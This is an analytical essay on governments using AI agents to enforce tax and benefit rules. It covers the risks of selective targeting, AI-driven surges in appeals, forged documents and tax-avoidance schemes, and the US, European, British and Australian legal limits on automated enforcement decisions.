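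A government can also target a particular group through its choice of which rules to automate, even if it enforces those rules against everyone they cover. If it automates only the rules for charities that receive foreign money, agents will treat all those charities equally but never contact the government's supporters.

#### Wealthy evaders

People with a lot of hidden income have the most to lose from better enforcement. *Tax Evasion at the Top of the Income Distribution* (Guyton, Langetieg and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the top 1% of Americans by income fail to report about 21% of their income. About six of those 21 percentage points are hidden well enough that ordinary random audits miss them. An agent that can trace money through 40 partnerships in an evening would take away a way of hiding income that workers such as waitresses don't have.

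The gain depends on which taxpayers the agency uses its agents to audit. If it starts with short mail audits because they are easy, low-paid workers will be the first to face more audits. To audit rich taxpayers, the agency also needs records of complicated business income and enough lawyers to defend its findings on appeal.

In an authoritarian state, it also matters which rich people lose. From 2003, Russia claimed tens of billions of dollars in back taxes and penalties from the oil company Yukos, whose main owner, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, had financed opposition parties. The European Court of Human Rights found in 2011 that Russia had treated the company unfairly in several ways, but that the evidence did not prove a political motive. In 2014, an arbitration tribunal in The Hague concluded that Russia's main aim had been to bankrupt Yukos rather than to collect tax. Yukos had used questionable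 tax shelters, which made the state's motive much harder to prove.

#### States that can barely enforce anything

In many poor countries, the state's weakness is a bigger problem than its strength. If a government can't collect taxes, it can't pay for courts or factory inspectors, and the rich and the violent make their own rules. AI agents could do some of the administrative work that such a government has never been able to afford.

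Stronger enforcement can even make citizens demand more of their government. In the Congolese city of Kananga, the government sent property tax collectors to randomly chosen neighbourhoods, where most residents had never paid a formal tax. Jonathan Weigel reports in *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (2020) that compliance was 11.6% there and 0.1% elsewhere. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were also about five percentage points more likely to attend a town hall meeting or submit an evaluation of the government.

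That effect requires a government that holds the meetings and doesn't punish people for what they say at them. Adding capacity without reducing discretion can also make extortion more profitable. In Punjab, Pakistan, an experiment paid property tax collectors more if they raised more revenue. *Tax Farming Redux* (Khan, Khwaja and Olken, 2016) found that revenue rose, but that most of the gain came from a small number of properties. Most owners paid no more tax and reported higher bribes instead. An official who can tell an AI agent to drop a case can still profit from a bribe, even though the agent has no use for one.

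#### What a log can reveal

Software can record every search and every dropped case, unlike an examiner's hunch, which leaves no record. The 2013 IRS dispute offers some support for this reply. IRS staff had written down their search terms, so TIGTA could find them, and a later search of the records found the left-wing terms as well. If employees had instead acted on private suspicion of the words "Tea Party", investigators would have had much less evidence.

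To help detect bias, a log has to cover searches as well as referrals. Pulte's four best-known referrals were all of Democrats or, in Cook's case, a Democratic president's appointee. If half of all possible targets were on each side, four random picks would all come from that side one time in 16, which is suspicious but far from conclusive. A record of every mortgage file opened would be much more informative, because it would show whose files were searched, who asked for them, and which apparent violations led to no action. With thousands of targets, statistics would reveal a bias much more reliably, as they did for audits of Black taxpayers.

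Someone independent must also be able to read the log. According to James's lawyers, Pulte fired FHFA's acting inspector general, Joe Allen, when Allen passed prosecutors a complaint about access to her records. In autumn 2026 Pulte moved to cut the inspector general's budget by more than 60%, and the office told Congress it would have to stop nearly all its criminal investigations (Kurtz, 2026, *Bill Pulte Guts the IG Office That Investigated Him*). He has no such power over the GAO, which works for Congress. The GAO agreed in December 2025 to investigate whether he had abused his position, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pulte Faces Federal Watchdog’s Probe After His Fraud Accusations* (2025).

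## How people and firms respond

The freelancer who gets a letter about her trip to Florida can give it to her own AI agent. The agent might find her receipts, draft an objection or, if she has been hiding income, help her hide it better. An agency that doesn't account for this will misjudge how many people obey its rules, appeal or get away with cheating.

### Obeying the rules at lower cost

At an hour per reply, American taxpayers would spend $3 billion worth of time answering a letter sent to all of them. If their agents cut each reply to five minutes, that would fall to $250 million. Agents could also prevent violations. The care worker who reported her pay rise three weeks late could let an agent watch her payslips and report the next rise the same day. That helps people who are confused or busy, but it doesn't stop a builder from deliberately leaving his cash jobs unreported.

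When many people rely on the same software, an agency may not need to check them one by one. In *Government-to-Robot Enforcement* (2019), the law professor Susan Morse proposes enforcing the law against the software. A tax program makes the same legal decision for every user who enters the same facts. If that decision is wrong, the government could collect the missing tax from the program's maker instead of the users.

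Suppose a program misreads a rule and 2 million users each underpay by $30. Writing to all of them at $5 a letter would cost the agency $10 million, and each of them would have to work out what they did wrong. A single case against the maker could recover the whole $60 million. The maker can also correct the program for everyone and spread the cost across its customers through its prices. Errors on this scale happen. In 2013, a mistake in how H&R Block's software filled in one form delayed refunds on about 600,000 American returns.

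Under the proposal, the agency would still have to check facts, because a maker can't reasonably be held liable for false figures that users type in. Makers would also have to be liable for overpayments as well as underpayments, or they would settle doubtful questions in the tax office's favour, at their customers' expense. AI agents add another difficulty, because the same agent may treat identical taxpayers differently. An agency would have to test it on thousands of invented taxpayers and charge the maker for the average error.

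A tax office can also send people a return with the figures already filled in. Goodman, Lim and colleagues estimated in *Automatic Tax Filing* (2021) that the IRS could accurately complete 41% to 48% of American returns from information it already has. But a pre-filled form also shows taxpayers what the office doesn't know. *Do Behavioral Nudges in Prepopulated Tax Forms Affect Compliance?* (Fonseca and Grimshaw, 2017) found in an experiment with British taxpayers that compliance dropped substantially when the form understated what people owed.

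General warnings at the moment of filing seem to achieve little. *Failure to CAPTCHA Attention* (Kettle, Hernandez and colleagues, 2017) describes a trial with 627,242 taxpayers in Guatemala, who saw a short message just before they filed online. Some messages asked for an honest declaration and others mentioned penalties, but none changed the average amount of tax declared. Australia's tax office uses its online form to ask people to check a deduction that looks high compared with those of similar taxpayers. This more specific warning is more promising because it tells the taxpayer that the office has noticed something about her own return.

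### More objections and appeals

German job centres, which pay the basic benefit for unemployed people, received 501,667 objections to their decisions in 2025, 78,310 more than in 2024, according to osna.fm's *Jobless Benefits Disputes and Lawsuits Surge in Germany*. The rise sped up in 2026. *Zwischen Ebbe und Flut* (Sell, 2026) reports that objections in the first seven months were 31% higher than in the same period of 2025, and urgent court applications were 125% higher.

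Urgent applications to the social court in Duisburg, which hears benefit disputes, rose from 705 in 2024 to 1,080 in 2025, and AI probably explains some of the increase. Sozialgericht Duisburg's *Pressebericht 2025* (2026) largely attributes it to people without lawyers who use AI to write to the court, some because they struggle with German and some because they can't find a lawyer. The filings are often extremely long and sometimes cite judgments that don't exist. The court has coped so far. Its backlog grew by only 4.4%, and the average lawsuit took 13.65 months, about a month less than in 2024.

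Urgent cases at German social courts rose by 47% in 2025, but nobody knows how much of the increase is due to AI. Walsroder Zeitung's *Sozialgerichte* (2026) notes that official statistics don't record which filings were written with AI's help. Sell mentions growing hardship among people on low incomes as another possible cause, and campaigners say that job centres have become harsher.

Caseloads have also risen in other countries, where AI's role is similarly uncertain. The Administrative Court in England and Wales, where people challenge the legality of official decisions, received 2,630 applications in the first half of 2026, compared with 3,647 in all of 2025. The judge in charge suspects AI is the cause, though Guy and Tomlinson (2026), in *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review*, leave the cause open. Australia's Fair Work Commission is only a comparison, because it hears disputes between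 workers and employers rather than challenges to official decisions, but its president also blames AI for its growing caseload. The commission handled a little over 30,000 cases a year until about 2023 and expected at least 50,000 in 2025–26, according to Dynamic Business (2026).

*Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) is the broadest survey. It identifies 84 surges in demand across 11 jurisdictions that officials or other credible sources attributed to AI. Government officials made the attribution in 58 of these cases. The survey does not claim that AI caused the surges, and some began before ChatGPT existed. In nearly all the cases, people used AI to write the text and did the rest by hand. Agents that submit an appeal and follow up on it by themselves could therefore increase these numbers considerably.

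One of the 84 cases shows that appeals can also fall. Dutch homeowners can object to the official valuation of their property, which affects their taxes. Many used firms that charged them nothing and earned their money from the costs that councils had to pay when an objection succeeded. A law that took effect in 2024 cut those payments. *Het was een fijn gesprek maar uw bezwaar helaas te laat* (2025) reports that the number of objections fell from 595,000 in June 2023 to 325,000 a year later. It fell again in 2026 even though property values had risen, according to the Waarderingskamer's *Staat van de WOZ 2026* (2026). At least in this case, the number of objections depended more on whether firms could make money from them than on how easy they were to write.

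Many people who object are right. Between a quarter and a third of the job-centre objections that finished in 2025 succeeded at least in part, and about half of those succeeded because the job centre had made a mistake or omitted something. Extra complaints may be weaker on average. The European Ombudsman (2026), who handles complaints about EU institutions, received 1,226 more complaints in 2025 than in 2024 but opened only 77 more inquiries. The office partly attributes the 54% rise in complaints to AI tools recommending the Ombudsman.

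### When 30% appeal

Suppose an agency sends 1 million notices a year, and the tribunal that hears appeals can decide 60,000. If 5% of recipients appeal, the tribunal receives 50,000 cases and can decide them all. If 30% appeal, it receives 300,000, and its backlog grows by 240,000 every year.

| Appeal rate | Appeals a year | Backlog after three years | Wait for someone who appeals then |
|---|---|---|---|
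| 5% | 50,000 | None | Short |
| 6.6% | 66,000 | 18,000 | 4 months |
| 10% | 100,000 | 120,000 | 2 years |
| 30% | 300,000 | 720,000 | 12 years |

The second row shows what happens if the 5% rate rises by 31%, as objections to German job centres did. A tribunal that was already near capacity can start to fall behind long before everyone has an agent.

The wait hurts whichever side doesn't hold the money. If people don't have to pay until the tribunal decides, an appeal is worth filing just for the delay, so the queue attracts more appeals. If the agency takes the money first, a claimant who lost her benefit by mistake may wait 12 years to get it back.

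The agency could review each case again before it goes to the tribunal, and if it settled four out of five, the tribunal could just handle the remaining 60,000. Otherwise, at a 30% appeal rate, the agency can send only 200,000 notices a year without creating a backlog. Its AI agents may be able to investigate everyone for a few dollars each, but the tribunal's capacity would still limit how many people the agency can pursue.

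But the low appeal rate may have been hiding a problem. Suppose 200,000 of the million notices are wrong. If only 50,000 people appeal, at least 150,000 people who owe nothing have not appealed, perhaps because they were frightened or didn't understand the letter. With 300,000 appeals, everyone who received a wrong notice might be among those appealing. The tribunal would be overwhelmed mainly because the agency had sent so many wrong notices, and the best remedy would be to make the notices more accurate.

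Governments can act faster by making appeals harder. In November 2026, Saxony and Hesse proposed a fee for German social courts, and a welfare association objected, according to *Immer mehr KI-Klagen an Sozialgerichten* (Deutschlandfunk, 2026). Schmitz and colleagues expect fees and similar obstacles to work, but warn that they mostly deter poorer and less capable people. A fee doesn't separate good appeals from bad ones, and it is a much bigger obstacle to someone disputing €30 of benefit than to a company disputing €3 million of tax. The Fair Work Commission chose a more precise remedy. Since 20 October 2026, it has required people who use generative AI to prepare documents to disclose that use and verify what the AI wrote, according to *Mopping up AI Slop* (Elachi, Kondilios and Bechara, 2026). The rule should reduce invented judgments but not the number of cases.

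### Moving the lie somewhere else

People who want to cheat will do it where the agency can't check. Ecuador's tax authority wrote to firms whose declared revenue was lower than other records showed. *Dodging the Taxman* (Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal, 2017) found that firms which corrected their returns raised their declared revenue to match, but also raised their declared costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue. The authority had no second record of the costs, so it collected almost no extra tax.

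Something similar happened in the United States after card companies began reporting to the IRS what they paid small businesses in 2011. According to *Does Credit-Card Information Reporting Improve Small-Business Tax Compliance?* (Slemrod, Collins and colleagues, 2017), the businesses most affected declared more receipts but largely offset the increase with higher expenses. Some of these may have been real expenses that the owners hadn't bothered to claim before. Either way, an agency that measures its success by the mismatches it resolves will overstate its gains.

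AI agents could close part of this gap by questioning expenses that a matching program has to accept, but the taxpayer's own agent can supply the answers. Schmitz and colleagues report that people in Brazil have tried to obtain disability benefits with AI-generated medical certificates, and that the authorities now use AI to detect such certificates. Employers face similar fraud. AppZen, which checks expense claims, told the Financial Times that AI-generated receipts made up about 14% of the fraudulent documents it saw in September 2025, up from none a year earlier.

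If anyone can produce a convincing hotel bill in seconds, a photograph of one proves little, so an agency would want to confirm the stay with the hotel. This is a good check on the freelancer's trip, but it means the agency collects more data about everybody, including people whose receipts were genuine.

Wealthy taxpayers have less need to forge anything, because they can look for gaps in the law. In *Can LLMs Identify Tax Abuse?*, Blair-Stanek, Holzenberger and Van Durme (2025) tested two 2024 models on 36 known American tax-avoidance schemes. They gave the models only the relevant law, the taxpayer's circumstances and the goal. An expert judged that 18 of the 72 schemes the models devised would work. One of them appeared to be new.

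The models were worse at recognising bad schemes. When Blair-Stanek and colleagues changed a step in each of 36 schemes so that it was certain to fail, three newer models still called between 12 and 20 of them legally arguable. A taxpayer who trusted such a model could face a large bill. Today's models are much stronger, so both results probably understate what they can do.

Tax offices can use the same ability. Blair-Stanek and colleagues gave all 36 schemes to IRS researchers but published only five, so as not to help people avoid tax. In *Can AI expose tax loopholes?*, Fratrič, Holzenberger and Amariles (2025) translate tax law into a formal language so that planning software can search it for loopholes before anyone uses them. Taxpayers can still act faster, because they can use a loophole the day they find it, while the tax office may have to wait for the legislature to close it.

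### People without an agent

AI help could narrow the gap between people who can afford professional advice and people who can't. A German lawyer who advises a poor client under the state's legal aid scheme gets €42, and Sell writes that the number of specialists in benefits law has been falling for years. Without a chatbot, many claimants in Duisburg would probably have had no help.

But the most capable agents cost money, and using one well requires someone who can tell when it is wrong. Each of the 36 schemes in the tax-avoidance study took an expert at least nine hours to write up and verify, and many of these experts charge more than $1,000 an hour. A rich taxpayer can pay an expert to check an agent's ideas, but a benefit claimant may not learn that her agent made up a court ruling until the court tells her. Others will have no agent, because they have no phone or bank account, can't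 prove their identity online, or don't want to show a company their medical records.

Free help can go largely unused. About 104 million American taxpayers were eligible for free commercial tax software in 2019, but the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration found that only about 2.5 million used it. More than 14 million others may have paid for a service they could have had for free. The IRS then built its own free program, Direct File, which handled nearly 300,000 returns in 2025 before the government cancelled it.

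The evidence on whether help changes the result is also mixed. The Taxpayer Advocate Service found in 2007 that people with a representative were nearly twice as likely to keep their earned income tax credit after an audit, but people with strong cases may be better at finding representatives. Greiner and Pattanayak avoided this problem in *Randomized Evaluation in Legal Assistance* (2012) by randomly choosing which unemployment claimants in Massachusetts were offered free help from Harvard law students. Of those offered help, 76% won their appeals, compared with 72% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. The offer also delayed the decision by about two weeks.

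Those claimants had already appealed, and the officials hearing their cases asked questions and looked for the facts themselves. Free help probably matters more for someone who would otherwise throw the letter away. An agency that already uses an agent on her case could have it look for evidence in her favour and explain in plain language how to object, so she would not have to find an agent herself.

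## Legal limits on enforcement by machine

Most of the rules that restrain tax and benefits agencies were written when an official had to handle every case. Many still protect someone whose file an AI agent has prepared, but others are much weaker when software does the official's work. Hardly any of the rules limit how many people an agency can pursue.

### Sharing tax records

Section 6103 of the tax code, which Congress tightened after the Nixon scandals, makes returns and nearly everything else the IRS knows about a taxpayer confidential unless an exception applies. One exception lets the IRS's own staff use the records for tax work. The IRS could therefore have an AI agent read all 150 million individual returns without breaking section 6103.

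ICE's request for the addresses of 1.28 million people has tested an exception to the confidentiality rule for tax data. The exception covers officials investigating crimes unrelated to tax. An official must ask in writing, give the taxpayer's name and address, and explain why the data may be relevant. The official also needs a judge's order to get the income and deductions that the taxpayer reported herself.

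In *Centro de Trabajadores Unidos v. Bessent* (2026), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused to block the information-sharing agreement between the IRS and ICE. It held that the IRS can probably disclose an address alone if the request is valid. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Updates on Litigation over the IRS-ICE Information-Sharing Agreement* (2026), the court also rejected the argument that Congress never meant the disclosure exception to cover mass requests, so on that reading, valid requests remain lawful however many there are.

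The IRS probably broke the law in how it handled ICE's requests. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia halted the sharing in November 2025 in *Center for Taxpayer Rights v. Internal Revenue Service* (2025), and the appeals court upheld that order in September 2026. The IRS had disclosed 47,289 addresses using software that checked only that ICE's address field contained five or nine digits. The digits did not have to form a real ZIP code, according to Law&Crime's *Appeals court slams Trump's 'weak sauce' argument for sharing tax returns*. FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE* reports that the judges called this automated review a "far cry" from how agencies are supposed to share data.

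They also objected that the IRS had not limited the data to people "personally and directly engaged" in an investigation, as the statute requires. A single ICE employee had received all the responses. The requirement of personal engagement also limits volume, perhaps by accident. If an officer can personally work on 100 investigations a year, handling 1.28 million requests in a year would take 12,800 officers. ICE could not use AI agents in their place, because the statute allows disclosure only to officers and employees, and software does not qualify as either.

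Another court, in Massachusetts, has barred ICE from using the addresses it already holds. The government appealed, and at a hearing in October 2026 judges suggested that its reading of the exception could let it target nearly anyone's tax returns, according to Law360's *1st Circ. Skeptical Of Legal Basis For IRS-ICE Data Sharing*.

### Acting on a match

Under the Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, US benefits agencies need a written agreement to compare their records with another agency's, and a board in each agency must approve it. Before an agency cuts someone's payment because of a match, it must generally verify the information independently, tell her what it found and give her time to contest it. She gets 30 days unless the benefit's own rules set a different period.

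Congress requires an agency verifying income or savings to confirm the amount, whether the person could actually use the money, and when she had it. An agency that had to confirm when people earned their money could not have relied on Robodebt's averages. Checking whether the person could use the money would clear a claimant who is only looking after a relative's savings.

The Act would bind an AI agent that checks every benefit claimant, but it does not require a human to verify matches, so an agent could write to the employer or bank in each case. That would protect individuals better than many agencies do now, but it would also remove the staff cost that discourages agencies from following up more matches. The Act also has large exemptions, including matching for tax administration and most matching within a single agency.

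In Europe, a court can strike down an entire data-matching system. The Dutch government's SyRI system could combine up to 17 categories of data, such as tax, benefits, housing and debts, to flag people who might be committing fraud. The government kept the risk model secret so that people could not adapt to it, and did not automatically tell people when the system flagged them. In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague ruled that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud can justify some intrusion, but found that neither it nor the people affected could check how SyRI worked.

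The same reasoning would apply to a secret system that checked everybody. But a government could respond by disclosing more and still check just as many people. In 2024 the Dutch parliament passed another law, which critics call "Super SyRI", on pooling data to fight fraud and organised crime.

### Choosing whom to examine

Section 7605(b) of the *Internal Revenue Code* forbids "unnecessary" examinations of taxpayers, but the Supreme Court read this limit narrowly in *United States v. Powell* (1964). The IRS can demand records without probable cause if it has a legitimate purpose, asks for relevant material that it does not already have, and follows the required procedures. The Court also repeated an older principle that an agency may investigate just to assure itself that nobody is breaking the law, a purpose that would closely fit a tax office examining everyone.

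The section also allows only one inspection of a taxpayer's books for each tax year, unless she asks for another or the IRS tells her in writing that another is necessary. This limit would bind an AI agent, and it could become more important as examinations get cheaper, because an office that can repeat one for $1 will be tempted to do so whenever a better model comes out. The IRS could still compare her return with bank reports every week, since that would not require her books.

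Section 7217 of the Internal Revenue Code, passed in 1998, bars the president, the vice president, their staffs and cabinet-level officials other than the attorney general from asking the IRS to start or stop an audit of a particular taxpayer. Anyone at the IRS who receives such a request must report it to the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration. Violations carry up to five years in prison. The section would have made it a crime for John Dean to ask the IRS to audit the McGovern supporters on his list. The campaign group Public Citizen (2026) argues that it also prevents a president from settling a lawsuit on terms that stop the IRS from auditing him.

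The ban covers requests to an IRS "officer or employee". If a White House aide had access to the IRS's AI agent and typed in a name, the government might argue that he had not asked any employee for anything. The words "directly or indirectly" should help a prosecutor rebut that argument, but an AI agent still has no legal duty to report the aide. The ban also covers only requests about a "particular taxpayer". An instruction to examine every charity that receives foreign money does not name a taxpayer, so the ban probably doesn't cover it, even if the aide has one charity in mind.

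#### Proving that the choice was unfair

A person who thinks the government singled her out because of her race or politics can challenge the case, but she will rarely win. In *United States v. Armstrong* (1996), Black defendants accused of dealing crack cocaine wanted to see how federal prosecutors in Los Angeles chose their cases. Their lawyers had found that all 24 crack cases the local public defender's office closed in 1991 had Black defendants. The Supreme Court refused them access to the prosecutors' files, ruling that they first needed some evidence that the government had not prosecuted similar people of other races.

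*Armstrong* is a criminal case, but courts use similar tests for civil enforcement. The US Tax Court adds another obstacle. Since *Greenberg's Express* (1974), it has generally refused to examine the IRS's motives for issuing a tax bill and considered only whether the person owes the money.

If an agency screens everyone, the evidence that *Armstrong* requires will exist, because the agency will have a list of the other 299 people who made the same mistake and received no penalty. But the web designer who embarrassed the governor needs evidence of unequal treatment before a court will order the agency to give her that list. Statisticians outside the agency might supply that evidence, as they did for audits of Black taxpayers, if the agency publishes enough data. Otherwise, *Armstrong* would protect an agency that investigates everyone about as well as it protects prosecutors now.

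### Leaving violations alone

Someone who wants an agency to act against somebody else gets even less help from the law. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal.

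The Court reasoned that an agency has to judge whether a violation occurred, whether it would win and whether its staff would be more useful elsewhere, and that judges are badly placed to second-guess these decisions. It also reasoned that when an agency does nothing, there is no act of coercion for a court to review. Courts can still step in if Congress has told the agency when it must enforce, and the Court left open what should happen if an agency adopts a policy so extreme that it amounts to abandoning its duties.

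If AI agents let an agency prepare a case for $5, it cannot easily argue that it has too few staff to enforce a rule. The other arguments for discretion remain, so an agency that knew about every violation could still ignore nearly all of them. The same discretion protects both leniency towards street vendors and favours to the minister's friends.

A written policy of leniency may be easier to challenge in court than an unwritten one. The appeals court in Washington will not review a decision to drop a single case, but it will sometimes review a general enforcement policy. An instruction that tells an AI agent to drop every case below $100 looks like a general policy. A competitor or campaign group would still need to show that the policy harmed it, but it would have a specific instruction to challenge. An agency that wants to avoid lawsuits therefore has a reason to keep its leniency vague.

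### A benefit cut prepared by an agent

The US Constitution requires fair procedure before the government takes away a benefit that someone is entitled to. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before it stopped their payments. The state had to let recipients speak to an impartial decision-maker and question the witnesses against them.

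In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits first and hold the hearing afterwards. Judges still use the test from that case. They weigh what the person stands to lose, how likely the current procedure is to get the decision wrong and how much an extra safeguard would help, and how much that safeguard would burden the government.

What happens to an AI agent's draft decision depends on what the official reads. *Contestability* describes a hypothetical taxpayer who sends in a lease, a utility bill and a letter from her employer, which the agent's summary mentions only as "address documents". Suppose the agent summarizes the same documents this way for a woman who gets $500 a month in housing aid, and drafts a decision to end the aid because records suggest that she has left the county. If she appeals, she will wait four months for a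 result, so a mistake would cost her $2,000 in the meantime.

The error rates below are assumptions, and staff time costs $186 an hour, as in the earlier estimates.

| Procedure before the cut | Wrong decisions | Average wrongful loss per case | Cost to the agency per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official reads the summary for 3 minutes | 10% | $200 | $9 |
| Official reads her documents for 15 minutes | 4% | $80 | $47 |
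| Official reads them and holds a hearing | 3% | $60 | $600 |

Reading the documents costs another $38 and prevents $120 of wrongful losses, so the case for it under *Mathews* is strong. The hearing costs a further $553 and prevents only $20 of those losses, so on these figures it would be worthwhile only if a wrong decision did more than $55,000 of harm.

She would probably still get the hearing under *Goldberg*, because the Court thought that losing the means to live is far worse than losing the same sum from savings. She might be evicted before the four months are up. A hearing is also more useful when the case depends on whom to believe. It adds little when the evidence is a lease, but it could matter a lot if the question were whether her lodger is really her partner.

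The balance between costs and benefits is the same for one case as for a million. *Mathews* therefore sets a minimum standard for each decision but no maximum number of decisions. Judges also consider the total, which can make high volume an argument for less protection. In *Van Harken v. City of Chicago* (1997), Richard Posner, by then a federal judge, upheld parking-ticket hearings that police officers did not have to attend. The city issued about four million tickets a year, and he calculated that requiring officers to attend would take up the time of 67 full-time officers.

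AI agents might shift the balance toward claimants. If an agent can find the employer's letter, show it to the official and prepare the papers for a hearing, the agency can no longer say that these safeguards cost too much. Claimants' lawyers should use this argument. A court may not accept it from the first claimant who raises it, but the argument gets stronger as safeguards get cheaper.

### Signatures and fines

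The freelancer who took the trip to Florida might also face a 20% penalty on her extra tax, about $200. Section 6751(b) of the tax code generally bars the IRS from imposing a penalty unless the immediate supervisor of the employee who proposed it approves in writing. Congress added this rule in 1998, partly to stop examiners from using penalties as a "bargaining chip", according to TIGTA's *Procedures Are Needed to Prevent Backdating Penalty Approvals* (2026).

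The rule requiring a supervisor's approval does not apply to a penalty that the IRS calculates automatically by electronic means, which generally means that a computer program proposed it without human involvement (Taxpayer Advocate Service, 2024). The U.S. Tax Court, for example, has upheld a late-filing penalty that a computer generated and no supervisor approved. The IRS can therefore avoid the requirement by taking people out of the process.

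For a late return, this makes sense because the computer only has to compare two dates. It makes much less sense for negligence, which depends on how careful the taxpayer was. The Taxpayer Advocate Service has therefore asked Congress to require a supervisor's approval for every negligence penalty.

IRS regulations published in the Federal Register (2024) limit the exception. If the freelancer disputes an automatic penalty and an IRS examiner considers her reply, a supervisor must approve the penalty. The IRS wrote this rule for computers that could not read letters. If an AI agent considers the reply instead of an examiner, the IRS could argue that the penalty is still automatic, which would leave her without a human decision even though she replied.

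Even when the rule applies, it requires little more than a supervisor's signature. Bloomberg Tax's *Supervisory Approval for Substantial Underpayment Penalty Properly Secured* (2025) describes a company that had deducted a $651 million loss and faced a 20% penalty. The company argued that the supervisor had failed to consider its defence, but the Tax Court held that he did not have to show reasoned decision-making. Courts are much stricter about whether the approval exists. In June 2026 an appeals court held that the IRS could not seize property to collect penalties when its appeals officer had not verified the approval, according to Current Federal Tax Developments' *The Absolute Mandate of Section 6330(c)(1) Verification*. A supervisor who approved 500 of an agent's drafts in one morning would therefore satisfy the rule if he dated the approvals correctly.

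The Constitution also bans excessive fines. Tyson Timbs, who had sold a small amount of heroin, lost a $42,000 car to the state of Indiana, although the maximum fine for his offence was $10,000. In *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the ban applies to states as well as the federal government, and Timbs eventually got his car back. A fine is excessive if it is grossly disproportionate to the offence, which is hard to show for a penalty of $200. Appeals courts disagree about whether some tax-related penalties count as fines. The ban would apply to penalties that an AI agent prepared, but courts compare each person's punishment with that person's offence, so a large number of proportionate penalties would not violate it.

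### When a human signature is not enough in Europe

Under Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people have a right not to face a decision with legal or similarly serious effects that is based solely on automated processing. A decision may still count as solely automated if an official's only role is to click "approve".

In December 2023 the EU's highest court extended the article to earlier steps. A German woman had been refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA gave the lender a low score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a number and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. For the same reason, an AI agent's draft could count as the decision if officials nearly always follow it. An agency whose officials approve 99% of drafts in three minutes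 each would have trouble showing that they do more than follow the drafts.

But Article 22 lets a country authorise fully automated decisions by law if it adds suitable safeguards, and Germany has done so for income tax. A human reviews any return on which the taxpayer has written an explanation in a special text field. German law also requires tax offices to send some randomly chosen returns to officials, so that officials don't see only the returns the risk software flags. Both safeguards would work for an agency that used AI agents to check everyone, but taxpayers' own agents could delay decisions by filling in the text field on every return.

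### Rules written for AI

Governments have started to write rules for AI itself, and these mostly cover how an agency builds, tests and supervises a system.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act treats benefits and taxes differently. It classes AI as "high-risk" if public authorities use it to decide whether someone qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, stop or reclaim those benefits. The developer must test the system, keep technical records and design it so that people can supervise it. The authority must assess the system's effects on fundamental rights and tell people that it is using the system on them. People also have a right to an explanation of the AI's role in a decision against them.

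These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027. For systems already in use by then, authorities have until August 2030 to comply, unless the developer significantly changes the design.

The Act has no matching category for taxes, and an explanatory passage excludes AI for the administrative proceedings of tax and customs authorities from high-risk law-enforcement AI. An agency that used agents to check every benefit claimant would therefore have to meet all these duties, while a tax office that did the same with taxpayers could avoid most of them. The reason is presumably that a benefit claimant has more to lose from a mistaken decision. But a self-employed builder wrongly billed €20,000 in tax might not see why he deserves less protection. The Dutch childcare allowance would probably count as a benefit, even though the tax office ran it.

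#### The United States

Federal agencies follow memo M-25-21, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects on someone's rights, even if a human oversees the decision. Agencies must test such systems before use, assess and monitor their effects, train the people who supervise them and give those affected a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. The memo allows waivers and exempts limited pilots, so it may not yet fully cover the IRS's case-building agent.

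An agency can apply these rules only to AI it knows it has. The GAO found that the IRS's inventory left out several AI tools contractors had supplied to help build criminal cases. It also found that 43 uses begun before August 2022 did not appear in the internal inventory until 2023 or later.

In February 2026 the IRS updated its AI policy to include the budget office's requirements. According to an opinion article in Accounting Today, *What does an AI-driven IRS mean for small accounting firms?*, the new section of the staff manual governs the use of AI in selecting and supporting audits. The section requires human review when AI helps select cases and sets out what staff must document when AI refers a case.

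This promise is easier to withdraw than a statute. For years, the IRS told its staff in the same manual that requests for addresses alone were invalid. When it changed its position for ICE in 2025, campaigners cited the manual in court. According to the D.C. Circuit, the judge replied that IRS manuals "do not have the force of law". A taxpayer who complained that no human had reviewed the AI's choice would probably get the same answer.

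#### Britain and Australia

Britain has moved away from the European approach. It inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, but the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it from February 2026. Organisations can now make most significant decisions by machine if they tell people, let them respond and contest the decision, and have a human intervene on request. Tighter limits still apply to decisions that use sensitive data, such as medical records in a disability claim. These rules don't apply if a human had "meaningful" involvement in the decision, and ministers can issue regulations on what that means.

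A British agency could therefore let an agent decide ordinary cases for everyone and offer human review only to those who object. This is cheaper than having an official approve every decision, but the review helps only people who open the letter about their case. More specific rules can still forbid this arrangement, as the DWP's code does for decisions based only on bank data.

In Australia, the Robodebt commission recommended a legal framework for automated decisions. It said the government should explain in plain language how such systems work and publish their business rules and algorithms so that independent experts could examine them. The government accepted the recommendation in principle in 2023 and consulted on a new law the following year. Parliament has already passed a narrower rule. From 10 December 2026, organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including federal agencies,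 must state in their privacy policies what kinds of significant decisions they use computer programs to make. These disclosures may help journalists and lawyers find another scheme like Robodebt, but they do not prevent an agency from running one.

Australian courts have also had to consider whether a machine can make a decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to let him off the interest on his debt if he paid a lump sum. He paid, and the tax office then demanded the interest. Two of the three judges sided with the tax office because no official had thought about the matter and reached a decision. A taxpayer could try the same argument against a bill from an AI agent, and it would be odd if only the tax office could use it. However, Australian statutes often provide that a computer's decision counts as an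 official's.

### No limit on the number of cases

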